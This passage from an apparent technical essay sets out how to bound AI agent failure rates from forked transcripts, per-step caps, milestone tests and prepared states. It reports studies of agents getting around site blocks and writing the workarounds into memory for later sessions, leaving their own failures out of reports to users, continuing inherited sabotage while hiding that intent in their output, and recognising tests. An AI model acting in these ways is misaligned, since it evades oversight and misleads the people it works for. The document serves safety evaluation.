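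Adding one sentence to a model's instructions can have the same effect. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place, and let each model choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With neutral instructions, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action. With an added sentence asking for consistency with past behaviour, they chose unsafe actions in 91–98% of scenarios. The sentence had little effect when the earlier actions were safe.

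Suppose that one in 100 transcripts labelled "three earlier harmful actions" also contains a sentence of this kind. A random sample of forks would show a failure rate of about 1%, and a tester who sampled 50 transcripts would have a 60% chance of never seeing the sentence. The model would still fail more than 90% of the time from the worst history. A label would have to record both the harmful actions and the sentence to identify such histories.

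An average over a label can sometimes serve as a bound. The proof shows that the average failure rate equals *H* times the mean conditional rate at entry, so that mean is an upper bound on the average failure rate, and a tighter one than the maximum. This bound can be computed without knowing *H*, but the forks must start from entry states in the proportions in which deployment produces them.

Multilevel splitting, the rare-event technique mentioned earlier, produces these proportions automatically. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes a version in which runs begin at the ordinary starting point, reach different parts of the next level on their own, and are copied from wherever they arrived. Transcripts that a tester wrote or selected don't come with these proportions. Even a properly weighted mean holds only while the mix inside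 *C* stays the same, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the history.

Finer labels help if they separate histories that behave differently. The aircraft system that Watson and colleagues studied estimated its heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. An equal mix of the two would give an error rate of about 27%, well below the 46% in the dark. The researchers therefore model each lighting condition separately, and they can still bound the error over any sequence of conditions without knowing when the light will change.

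Splitting a label in two does not prove that the parts are uniform, but Bacci and Parker have a method that does not require uniformity. They group states into boxes, for example all positions of a pole within a certain range of angles and speeds. They divide each box until the controller takes the same action throughout each part, follow every part forward, and assume the least favourable part at each step. They prove that the resulting maximum for a box is at least the failure probability of every state inside it. If the maximum is too high to be useful, they split the box and compute again.

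That calculation needs an exact model of the environment and a small network (theirs had three layers of 64 units). Nobody has either for a language-model agent on the open internet. Testers can instead look for the worst histories under a label, but the worst one they find is usually not the worst there is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest probability rose predictably with the number of prompts. The highest rate among 200 tested histories is therefore probably lower than the highest among the millions that deployment will produce.

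### Entry sets that lie too close to the failure

A developer can always find an entry set that no failure bypasses by placing it late enough. For example, every deletion of a database passes through the states in which the agent has typed the delete command and is about to press enter. But the conditional failure rate in those states is close to one, so any valid bound on it is barely more informative than a bound of one, which holds for every agent.

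Methods that multiply conditional probabilities, as multilevel splitting does, make the trade-off explicit. In the one that *SCARCE* (2026) applies to attacks on language models, each factor is the probability of reaching the next in a series of nested events, and the standard choice is 0.1 per level. For a failure that happens once in a million episodes, that makes six levels. If the states within each level all have the same conditional rate, a developer could place the entry set at any of them:

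| Position of the entry set | Probability of entering | Conditional failure rate, and so the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Second level | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fourth level | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The failure itself | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The two probabilities in each row multiply to one in a million. Without reach data, the developer can claim only the figure in the last column, which gets worse as the entry set moves later. But forks produce enough failures to measure only from the later sets, so a developer who chooses an entry set because it is easy to test will tend to end up with a bound too weak to use.

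It is also easy to place the set too late by accident. Shen and colleagues define a point of no return as the step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each step they test. They found one in each of the 47 failed trajectories of their main agent. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop in the chance of success, and the step where that drop occurred was usually unremarkable. In one case, the agent ran a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. The agent failed in 23 of 32 forks started before the search and in all 32 started after it, although it had not yet changed any files.

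AI models that read the transcripts rarely spotted these moments. Four models gave 188 answers about where the failed runs went wrong, and only seven named the step with the largest drop. These runs failed to fix a bug, and an agent's drift into harmful behaviour may be more visible. Still, if an entry set begins at the first alarming line of a transcript, the outcome could already be nearly settled.

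### How the average limits dangerous states

The proof also works in the other direction. Choose a threshold *a*, and let *r* be the probability that an episode ever enters a state whose conditional failure rate is at least *a*. Sort the episodes that do so by the first such state they enter. Each of these states leads to failure with probability at least *a*, so at least *r* times *a* of all episodes enter one and then fail. There may be other failures too, so

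$$\text{average failure rate} \ge r\,a, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r \le \frac{\text{average failure rate}}{a}.$$

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939 for betting games. Like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, the conditional failure rate at each step of an episode equals the average of its possible values after the next step. If it starts at five in a million and climbs to 5% in a few episodes, it must fall or stay low in nearly all the others.

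In the running example, the average is 5.1 failures per million episodes, so at most one episode in about 9,800 can enter a state with a conditional failure rate of 5% or more. The true figure is one in 10,000, so the limit can be close to exact. States with a rate of at least 50% can occur in at most 10.2 episodes per million.

*r* is also at least the average failure rate, because every failing episode ends in a state where failure has already happened and the conditional rate is one, which meets any threshold. Between 5.1 and 10.2 episodes per million must therefore reach a state with a conditional failure rate of at least 50%, so the episodes that reach such a state without failing cannot outnumber those that fail.

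The limit is looser when the average is higher. If an agent's true average rate of harm were 5%, up to one episode in eight could still enter states in which it does harm 40% of the time.

A reviewer can use the inequality to check a safety case quickly. Suppose a developer claims an average of at most one failure in 100,000 episodes, but in the logs one episode in 1,000 enters states from which at least 5% of forks fail. If the forks are faithful and cover those states properly, the average must be at least five failures in 100,000 episodes, five times the claimed maximum. This comparison is valid only if the logs and the claim describe the same agent and the same mix of tasks.

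### A target of one in 100,000

Suppose the safety case for the running example has to show that at most ten episodes per million end in failure. The agent meets this target, with a true average of 5.1 per million, but a developer who has only the worst-state bound of 5% cannot show this, because the bound is 5,000 times the target. The failed argument is not evidence that the agent is too dangerous. To make the case, the developer needs either a lower conditional rate or some evidence about reach. In this example, it would be enough to show that fewer than about one episode in 5,000 enters the risky class.

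Cutting the conditional failure rate to one in 100,000 in every entry state would meet the target without any data on how often episodes reach those states. Even if a product change led every episode to a stray password, no more than one in 100,000 would fail. Episodes that never find a password fail only once in 10 million, so no mix of the two kinds can exceed the target. This bound applies to a single episode, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs a separate analysis.

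The hard part is showing that the bound holds in every entry state. Suppose the developer requires a second system to approve each deletion, and it wrongly approves one harmful request in 5,000. If that rate holds whatever the agent's history, the conditional failure rate falls from 5% to one in 100,000. But the approver may average one in 5,000 and still accept every request that mentions an emergency. Histories in which the agent has wrongly concluded that there is an emergency would then be as dangerous as before. To rule this out with forks alone, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure from each entry state to show a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. These runs are unnecessary if the agent's password does not allow it to delete anything.

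## Extending the bound over many steps and repeated attempts

The approver in the last example wrongly accepted one harmful deletion request in 5,000, which brought the conditional failure rate down from 5% to one in 100,000. That figure is correct only if the agent asks once. If an agent that tries to delete the database can submit 100 requests, and the approver's error rate is the same each time, the chance that at least one request gets through is about 2%. The conditional failure rate is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times the target. The safety case must limit the chance of failure over the whole episode, and the approver's error rate limits it only for the next step.

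### Adding up a per-step cap

A per-step cap is an upper bound on the probability that the next step causes a failure. It has to hold in every safe state, meaning every reachable state in which no failure has happened yet. Write *h* for the cap (a single number, unlike the first-entry probabilities *h*(*s*) above) and *T* for the largest number of steps in an episode. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1-(1-h)^T \le hT.$$

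An episode survives its first step with probability at least 1 − *h*, and the same is true of each later step because the cap applies in every safe state. Multiplying *T* such factors gives the middle expression. The simpler bound *hT* holds because the first failure must come at one of the *T* steps, and each step contributes at most *h*. Both bounds depend on the number of steps but not on reach probabilities, since the cap is the same in every safe state, and neither requires the steps to be independent.

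| Steps | Bound with a cap of 1 in 1,000 | Simpler bound *hT* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 500 | 39% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | none (over 100%) |

Only steps at which the failure could happen count towards *T*. An agent that reads 400 files and submits three payments has three opportunities to pay the wrong person. *T* has to be the maximum number of opportunities in an episode, preferably one that software enforces by ending the episode after, say, 20 payments. A developer who knows only the average number of opportunities can still multiply it by *h* to bound the average failure rate. But that average depends on deployment conditions, as reach probabilities do, and an attacker may be able to raise it by prolonging episodes.

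Establishing a per-step cap by testing takes no fewer steps than testing complete episodes. To keep a 50-step episode's failure rate below one in 100,000, the cap has to be one in 5 million. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 15 million failure-free single steps from each state, as many steps as in 300,000 complete 50-step runs. Per-step caps are more useful when they come from a component that acts at every step, such as a permission check, because developers can study its error rate separately.

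The calculation also works backwards from an acceptable total to a limit for each step. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and monitoring AI risk, divides an allowed failure probability equally among three components of risk and all future steps. If the total is 1% over 100 steps, each component may contribute at most one in 30,000 per step. Predicted probabilities must stay below that limit by enough to cover calibration error, so a predictor that could be off by one in 10,000 would be useless here. Equal shares are simple, but they leave much of the allowance unused if the danger is concentrated in a few steps.

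### When the risk per step grows

The cap must hold throughout an episode, but short tests cover only the early part. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and later had them resume the task. After a short history, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke the rule while completing the task in 1.0% of runs. After a long but harmless history, it did so in 12.4%. When the user restated the rule after the long history, the rate was again 1.0%. A cap based on the short-history rate would be about 12 times too low for long histories.

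The same researchers also prove a lower bound. If the probability of failure at each opportunity is at least *ε* after any history without a failure, then the risk over *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent with at least a 0.1% chance of failure each time has at least a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 opportunities. An agent that runs indefinitely has a chance of never failing only if its risk per opportunity falls fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

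Their remedy restores the relevant rule to the agent's instructions and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. With this remedy, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 103 scenarios, each run five times. However, if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, 103 scenarios without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 3% at 95% confidence.

### Conversations with an attacker

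The bound soon becomes too weak to use unless the cap is tiny. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chatbots facing an attacker who sees each reply before choosing the next message. The calculation starts from the lowest probability, over all safe states, that the conversation stays safe for one more turn. If that probability is 95%, the guarantee falls to 60% over 10 turns, 36% over 20 and 8% over 50. It stays above 90% for only two turns.

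A tighter guarantee requires more information about how conversations develop. Liu and colleagues sort conversation states into *modes*, which are clusters of similar conversations, and bound turns within a mode separately from turns that change mode. In their example, each of 17 turns within a mode is safe with a probability of 98%, and each of three turns that change mode with a probability of 70%, which gives 24% for the whole conversation. They compare this with 12%, which assumes 90% at every turn, but 90% cannot be the worst case if some turns are safe with a probability of only 70%. Assuming 70% at every turn would guarantee less than 0.1%. The improvement depends on knowing that the conversation changes mode at most three times, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

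Liu and colleagues also propose a property called *safety persistence*, which requires that from any safe state, whatever the attacker does, the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region with probability at least *β*. This guarantees safety over *k* turns with probability at least *β*<sup>*k*</sup>. They describe this as an improvement when *β* exceeds the lowest per-turn probability of staying safe, but it never can, because *β* is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe and also keeping that distance. The gain they report for the chat model LLaMA-2, an estimated 0.79 against 0.78, must therefore come from how the two values were estimated. The guarantee also still shrinks exponentially with the number of turns.

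No stronger bound follows from the per-turn probability alone. Liu and colleagues construct a conversation in which each turn draws a new state that is safe with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier turns. If that probability is 95%, the chance that 20 turns are all safe is exactly 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so a general bound that guaranteed a higher chance would be false for this conversation.

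In the experiments, the certificate also covers only attackers who change a reference message by at most five characters. It doesn't cover Crescendo, an attack that leads a model from harmless questions to a harmful request over several turns. GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn trials of a Crescendo-style attack, above its certified 32%, but Liu and colleagues used fixed templates, which they call a weaker version of the attack. They also estimated each mode's safety from the share of safe replies to 100 edited prompts. This gives a sample average, but the theorem requires the minimum.

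### Agents that finish or stop

Most episodes end before the agent has used every opportunity to fail. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) models each attempt as leading to approved completion, a safe stop, an escape from the permitted scope, or continuation. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of escape and a 4% chance of ending the episode harmlessly. The probability of escape then never exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, however many attempts the agent may make. Without the harmless endings, it would reach 63% after 100 attempts and keep rising.

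Bouke derives this ceiling for constant rates. It also holds for varying rates if, in every safe state, the chance of escape is at most 1% and the chance of a harmless ending is at least 4%. A developer who can prove both limits does not need to count opportunities.

The limit on harmless endings is hard to prove for tasks that an agent cannot complete within the rules, because the agent must then stop by itself or be stopped. Of the 22 incidents Bouke reviewed, six involved such tasks and 13 involved agents that carried on instead of stopping. Published tests offer little help, because 79 of 102 evaluations counted running out of attempts as an ordinary failure to complete the task, and none reported everything needed to estimate the rates. Even well-measured rates, like the results of forks, may not carry over to a different limit on attempts.

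### Harm that needs several successes

In all these cases, a single bad step is enough to cause the harm. Other harms require an agent to pass several milestones in order, such as renting a server, installing a copy of itself there and keeping it running. These harms occur only if the agent succeeds, so a failed attempt is a safe outcome. The caps on the probability of passing each milestone multiply, which can make the final bound very small. The caps on the early milestones limit how often the agent reaches the later ones, so nobody has to measure that rate in deployment.

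Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse what tests that start from a prepared state at each milestone can establish about a *campaign*, a series of many attempts at the same goal. Each attempt is one try at the next milestone and uses one unit of the budget. A success moves the agent forward one milestone, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint. A failure therefore erases all progress if the only checkpoint is the start, and none if there is a checkpoint after every milestone. The milestones between one checkpoint and the next form a segment.

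Their bound counts the places in a campaign where the decisive successes could fall. With four milestones and no saved progress, the agent must succeed four times in a row. In a campaign of 100 attempts, that run could end at any attempt from the fourth to the hundredth, which makes 97 possible windows. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall on any four of the 100 attempts, and there are 3,921,225 ways to choose them. Each possibility has a probability no higher than the product of the four caps, so adding them up gives a bound. For *k* milestones with caps *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, divided into *a* segments, and a budget of *B* attempts,

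$$\Pr(\text{completion within } B \text{ attempts}) \le \binom{B-k+a}{a}\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k.$$

With a cap of 1% at each of four milestones and 100 attempts, the results are as follows.

| What a failure erases | Possible placements | Bound on completion |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 97 | about 1 in a million |
| Progress since the halfway checkpoint | 4,753 | about 1 in 21,000 |
| Nothing | 3,921,225 | 3.9% |

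If the attempts are independent and each succeeds exactly 1% of the time, an agent that keeps its progress has a 1.8% probability of completing the task. The bound is about twice that because the count leaves out the requirement that the remaining attempts fail. The gap between the first and last rows is still real, and comes entirely from how much progress a failure erases.

The theorem allows the agent to adapt, remember and take advice from users, but it has three conditions. First, the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcut or other route to the goal, and can keep progress after a failure only at a checkpoint. Second, every attempt must use up part of the budget. Third, the cap at each milestone must hold after every possible history, whatever the agent's memory or the software around it contains.

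Whether a failure erases progress depends on the deployment. Wiping an agent's machine and memory helps only if nothing useful, such as a stolen password that still works, survives elsewhere. The incidents Bouke reviews include internal tests in which agents built an improvised message board. Resetting one of those agents would not have erased what it had posted for the others.

### A cause shared by the whole campaign

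Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a short counterexample to show why the caps must hold after every history. In it, a campaign has two milestones, two attempts and no loss of progress. A hidden variable, fixed before the campaign starts, is one with probability *r* and zero otherwise. Every attempt succeeds if the variable is one and fails if it is zero.

Suppose *r* = 0.01. Every campaign that passes the first milestone also passes the second, so the true probability of completion is *r*, or one in 100. A tester who starts a fresh campaign for each test run finds a 1% success rate at each milestone and multiplies the two rates to get one in 10,000. The condition on histories fails because, once the agent has passed the first milestone, its chance of passing the second is 100%. With four milestones, the product would be one in 100 million, but the true probability would still be one in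 100.

The hidden variable might be an administrator's password that works on every machine, a flaw in the sandbox, or the task itself. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports running a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them. Two modified versions then made another eight attempts between them at each of those 83 tasks, and 76 remained unsolved. Eight failures do not prove that a task is impossible, since an agent that solves it one time in ten would fail all eight runs 43% of the time. Still, the paper concludes that the outcome on most tasks does not depend on the run.

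*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore describes an agent by the whole distribution of its success probabilities across tasks. The spread of that distribution determines how wrong the product is. Suppose each campaign has its own success probability, the same at both milestones, and its two attempts are otherwise independent. If these probabilities have mean *r* and variance *v*, the chance that both attempts succeed is *r*<sup>2</sup> + *v*. For example, if one campaign in ten has a success probability of 10% and the rest have a probability of zero, the mean is 1%, but the chance that both attempts succeed is one in 1,000, ten times the product of one in 10,000.

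A shared cause is less of a problem for bounds that add probabilities. If the chance of a first failure at each step, averaged over deployment, is at most *h*, then the chance of any failure over *T* steps is at most *hT*, however the steps depend on one another. The slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup> can be false under the same assumption, because the failures might be spread so that no two fall in the same episode. A developer who has not shown that the steps are independent can therefore claim only *hT*. Bouke makes the same point about groups of agents. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 63% if they are independent, but it can be anything from 0.1% to 100% if they are not.

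### Forty failed runs

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to a 2024 test from *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities*. In that test, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models a task called "Implement paper", which they divided into four milestones. Each model failed all ten of its unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian method to estimate that the chance of one complete trial succeeding was below one in 2,700. They made no claim about repeated attempts.

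The reanalysis calculates how many attempts the same record can cover if the risk of completion must be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence, meaning the method would wrongly approve an unsafe agent at most one time in 40. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone would fail all forty runs one time in 40, so the record cannot rule out such an agent. Its chance of four successes in a row would be about one in 16,600, and adding this up over 166 windows of four consecutive attempts gives just under 1%. Since *B* attempts contain *B* − 3 windows, the record covers 169 attempts if every failure resets all progress. The researchers raised this to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that uses the exact risk instead of the sum over windows.

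If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty runs cover only 10 attempts. Four of those are the minimum for completing the task, which leaves room for just six failures. Additional testing also helps much less in this case:

| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Attempts covered if failures reset everything | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
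| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

For a campaign of a million attempts and a risk of at most one in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that a tester would need about 1,200 failed runs with full reset and about 16 million without any reset.

Checkpoints also affect how many test runs each milestone should get. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones, makes 10,000 attempts, and has a checkpoint after the third milestone. It will rarely pass the first three in a row, but if it does so early enough, it will almost certainly pass the fourth. Runs at the fourth milestone therefore add almost nothing to the safety case. The researchers prove that when completion is rare and the budget is large, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the runs equally among the milestones in segments that the agent is unlikely to complete.

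All these figures depend on the caps holding after every history. Without that condition, a shared cause could make the chance of passing all four milestones as high as the chance of passing one. The forty failed runs then could not rule out an 8.8% chance of success in a single pass, which exceeds the 1% target even with only the four attempts that the task requires.

### Prepared states and other routes

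Results from prepared states apply to deployment only if the agent does no better from the states it reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this untested condition the transport assumption. A prepared state might lack the notes, half-built tools or spare passwords that an agent would have collected on the way. Its success rate from the prepared state would then be too low to serve as a cap.

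Milestone tests can also miss successes by other routes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with ordinary complete runs on ten tasks that the agents could sometimes complete, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task when a complete run had to pass every milestone in order to count as successful, and on seven when any correct final answer counted. Under the second definition, the milestone method consistently underestimated the true rate, which for a dangerous capability would make the agent look safer than it is. The agents had found routes that the milestones left out, although Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks.

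The close agreement under strict scoring only weakly supports the transport assumption, because Højmark and colleagues took their starting states from the agents' own successful runs. Phuong and colleagues instead used solutions written by people. A developer can check such states by comparing the agent's success rate from them with its rate from states it reached unaided. This comparison isn't possible for "Implement paper", because neither model passed even the first milestone without help.

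## Choosing the states the bound must cover

A worst-state bound applies only to the set of states the developer specifies. If that set leaves out a state that deployment can produce, the bound is false. Including states that deployment cannot produce, or in which the harm is already certain, keeps the bound true but makes it too high to use.

In the running example, a reliable approver would cut the conditional failure rate to one in 100,000. Suppose the developer tested only histories in which the agent found the password in a file, and forgot those in which another agent passed it on with a note saying the deletion was already approved. If one episode in 10,000 enters such a state and 60% of those episodes fail, the average failure rate is at least 60 per million, six times the claimed maximum of 10 per million. The developer could not tell this from the test results. If the developer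 instead adds states in which the agent holds administrator rights that its account can never obtain, and the agent fails 40% of the time from those states, the bound rises to 40%. That bound is still true, but it is too high to be useful.

A developer who is unsure whether to include a state should include it, because a false bound can lead to the release of a dangerous agent, while a loose one mostly causes delay and expense. The developer should leave a state out only for a reason that a reviewer can check. The best reason is a mechanism that prevents the state, such as an account that cannot receive the rights the state requires. Absence from the logs is weaker evidence. If a state never appeared in a million independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is still about three per million, and the developer would have to add that to the bound.

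Some states need no such argument. The earlier proof sorts episodes by the first state in the set that they enter, so the developer can drop any state that an episode reaches only through another state in the set. For example, an agent that has typed the delete command must already have found the password, and forks started when it found the password include whatever it typed later. This removes many states in which failure is nearly certain. With a per-step cap, the developer can't drop these states, because the cap has to hold in every safe state.

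### What to settle before testing

The developer should define the set in writing before running any tests. Otherwise, after a bad result, the developer may be tempted to decide that the state was unrealistic. The definition should specify who or what can select the state, what each selector can change, and where in the episode the entry set lies.

| Selector | What it can change | What can limit it |
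|---|---|---|
| Chance | Outages, missing files, partial or slow replies | Software that ends the episode after a fault |
| User | The task, the instructions, the settings and the files supplied | The options that the product offers |
| Attacker | Any outside text that the agent reads, and when it arrives | Channels that are closed to outsiders |
| Another model | Inherited history, shared files, messages | Isolation between agents |
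| The agent itself | Its notes and files, and the route it takes | Permissions, and wiping its memory between episodes |

Several selectors can act in one episode. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) planted harmless errors in agents' environments and observed the responses. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 had to analyse an online file that did not exist. It received a "page not found" error, worked out that something was blocking that site in particular, and stopped. But the researchers had switched on a setting, available to any user, that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal. The agent then found two ways around the block and wrote instructions for them into a memory that later sessions read, so the next episode would have begun in a state the agent had prepared. Testing the error without the setting would have missed both the workarounds and the change to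 memory.

Agents can also select states for one another. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in July 2026 in which one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The agent included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left, and later agents found and used them. A developer who assumed that every run starts with nothing left over from earlier runs would have left those states out of the bound.

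The position of the entry set matters because selectors may still be active after it. If an attacker can act later in the episode, the forks must let the attacker act. A fork that replays a fixed web page measures the failure rate against an attacker who no longer adapts. The developer can avoid this problem by placing the entry set after the last outside influence, provided the agent still has a real choice to make then.

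Moving the starting state by even a few steps can change the failure rate considerably. When Anthropic forked the Claude Mythos 5 incident near the model's harmful actions, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of forks if the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% if it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. All the reminded states fit the label "has been told the scope", but a developer who forked only from the moment just after the reminder would report the lowest failure rate among them.

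### Forks from near misses and real failures

It is easiest to justify including a state when it has already occurred. If a developer forks from a near miss logged in deployment and restores the state faithfully, they don't need to argue that deployment could produce it. However, the logs may not contain the other states that matter.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of this kind that starts from actual failures. The researchers collected internal coding sessions in which either Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. They cut each session just before the destructive action and had both models choose what to do next. Each model chose a destructive action less than half the time.

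When testers choose states because a failure followed, forks from those states may still fail far less than 100% of the time. If 1,000 states each had a conditional failure rate of 1%, about ten of the original runs would fail, but forks from those ten states would still fail only 1% of the time. Testers must therefore exclude the original failures when they estimate the failure rate from these states. A state in which the agent happened to behave well may also be just as dangerous as one in which it failed.

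Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 whichever model's sessions the researchers used, but the size of the gap depended heavily on that choice. Anthropic points out that reusing sessions in which older models misbehaved creates a related bias, because a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look safer than it is. Anthropic doubts that this bias was large in its own comparison. But even a few missing states can matter for a worst-state bound, so the set needs near misses from the new model's own use. Those near misses don't exist until someone has used the model, which is one reason to begin with a limited release.

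Editing a fork removes its main advantage, which is that it starts from a state known to have occurred. At the point where Anthropic's internal research model had called off its attack on a real company, unedited forks backed off 5.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, the rate was zero. It was 100% when they added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that the target was real, and 14% when they added a neutral opening to the reasoning. These edits helped Anthropic find out what the model was responding to. But each edited transcript is a new state, and the original transcript does not show that the new state could occur.

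### Injected faults

Testers can also introduce a fault into an ordinary task. Software often fails, so a short argument is usually enough to show that deployment could produce such a state. This method can reach states that are missing from the logs, and testers can run the same task without the fault for comparison.

Jha and colleagues, at Cornell University, built seven such pairs. Four of the faults were on the agent's own machine: a missing file, a missing software package, a file the agent lacked permission to read, and a protected file that required administrator rights. The other three were online: a page that did not exist, a page without the requested details, and a page that was blocked after too many requests. Nobody attacked the agents or gave them malicious instructions. The researchers tested nine models in five agent programs and used a language model to look for unsafe behaviour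 in the transcripts, with categories that human reviewers had decided on.

Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. In 406 runs without a fault, the same method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The agent had completed its task in all 406 runs, which probably makes the fault-free condition look slightly safer than it was, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

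The definition of unsafe behaviour was broad, and included emailing strangers for help, switching off a check on a website's identity, and advising the user to loosen file permissions. The 64.9% is therefore not a rate of serious harm, and a developer with a narrower definition of failure would have to recount the failures. But small faults sometimes had serious consequences. In an early trial, a GPT-5.2 agent that could not find a text file on a researcher's website downloaded every text file in the researcher's public code collections. One contained test questions about making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

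The 64.9% figure is an average over a mix of faults that the researchers chose, so it is also not an upper bound on the rate for each fault. The faults differed greatly. With GPT-5, a missing file produced 53 cases of agents reading or revealing unrelated local material in 72 runs, while a missing software package produced only six unsafe behaviours of any kind in another 72. The nonexistent web page made up more than half of all GPT-5 runs with a fault, so it influenced the average far more than any other fault. A developer who needs a bound would have to start from the most dangerous fault and look for worse versions of it.

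There is also evidence that both the faults and the model's response to them occur in deployment. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos Preview and found that the model got around restrictions most often when it lacked the access a task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. The rest of the test environment needs a separate justification. Jha and colleagues gave most of their coding agents full access to files and commands, a setup they consider typical of real use, and in one scenario the agent could take administrator rights without a password. A developer whose product rules this out can leave that state out of the set.

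The researchers call their catalogue of behaviours a lower bound on what can happen, mainly because they tested a fixed list of faults one at a time. Real systems can fail in several places at once, and users' settings add further combinations. In a pilot with Opus 4.8, the setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal raised the number of medium- and high-severity behaviours from 39 to 52, with 40 runs in each condition.

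### Transcripts written by another model

Some states are too rare to find in logs, and no simple fault will produce them. Testers can have another model write a history that leads to such a state. This lets them test almost any state, but it doesn't show whether the agent would ever reach it. The UK AISI study mentioned at the beginning illustrates both this benefit and this drawback, because it tested the same four Claude models with and without such a history.

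The first part of the study used 297 scenarios in which a model worked without human help as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's own continued operation. Language models and people then checked the transcripts for sabotage and found none. The few cases that the automated graders flagged were grading errors, although all four models tested sometimes left tasks partly undone. If each scenario counted as one independent run, the 95% confidence upper bound on the true sabotage rate would still be about 1%.

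The sabotage transcripts in the second part included reasoning that showed the intent to sabotage, and the testers revised them repeatedly to make them realistic. The testers then recorded whether each model actively continued the sabotage or revealed it, and compared the model's private reasoning with what it told the user. Anthropic also reports the results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

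| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Of those cases, reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% | not reported separately |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 (preview) | 0% | none to compare |

The last column shows that Mythos Preview usually reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. A safeguard that reads only the model's output would miss many of these cases. The conditional failure rate fell from 12% to 7% between two versions of one model, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for another.

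UK AISI considers the second part less direct evidence because the models might never encounter such contexts in the real world. A model working alone would first have to begin the sabotage, which none of them did in the first part. The testers still value the result, partly because a model that shares work with others may inherit a transcript from one of them and should then notice and correct what went wrong. The other reason is that a model that continues sabotage might be more likely to start it in an untested context, though UK AISI says the nature of this relationship remains unclear.

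Only the first reason justifies including these transcripts in the set a bound must cover. If the product lets one model take over from another, or read another's working files, the states are reachable and the developer has to cover them. Otherwise, a sabotage transcript can arise only if the agent itself decides to begin sabotage. The developer would then do better to place the entry set before that decision, since a bound that starts afterwards leaves out the most important choice. In either case, 7% is an average over many transcripts and cutting points, so some of them may have much higher failure rates.

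Opus 4.7 may also have scored zero because it suspected a test and behaved better than it would in deployment. UK AISI found that it was notably more likely than the other models to remark, without prompting, that it might be in a test. But a model may recognize tests without mentioning them. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 rarely raised the possibility unprompted, yet when asked to tell real deployment transcripts from ones made with the continuation pipeline, they were right 74% and 80% of the time, respectively.

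### Prefill awareness

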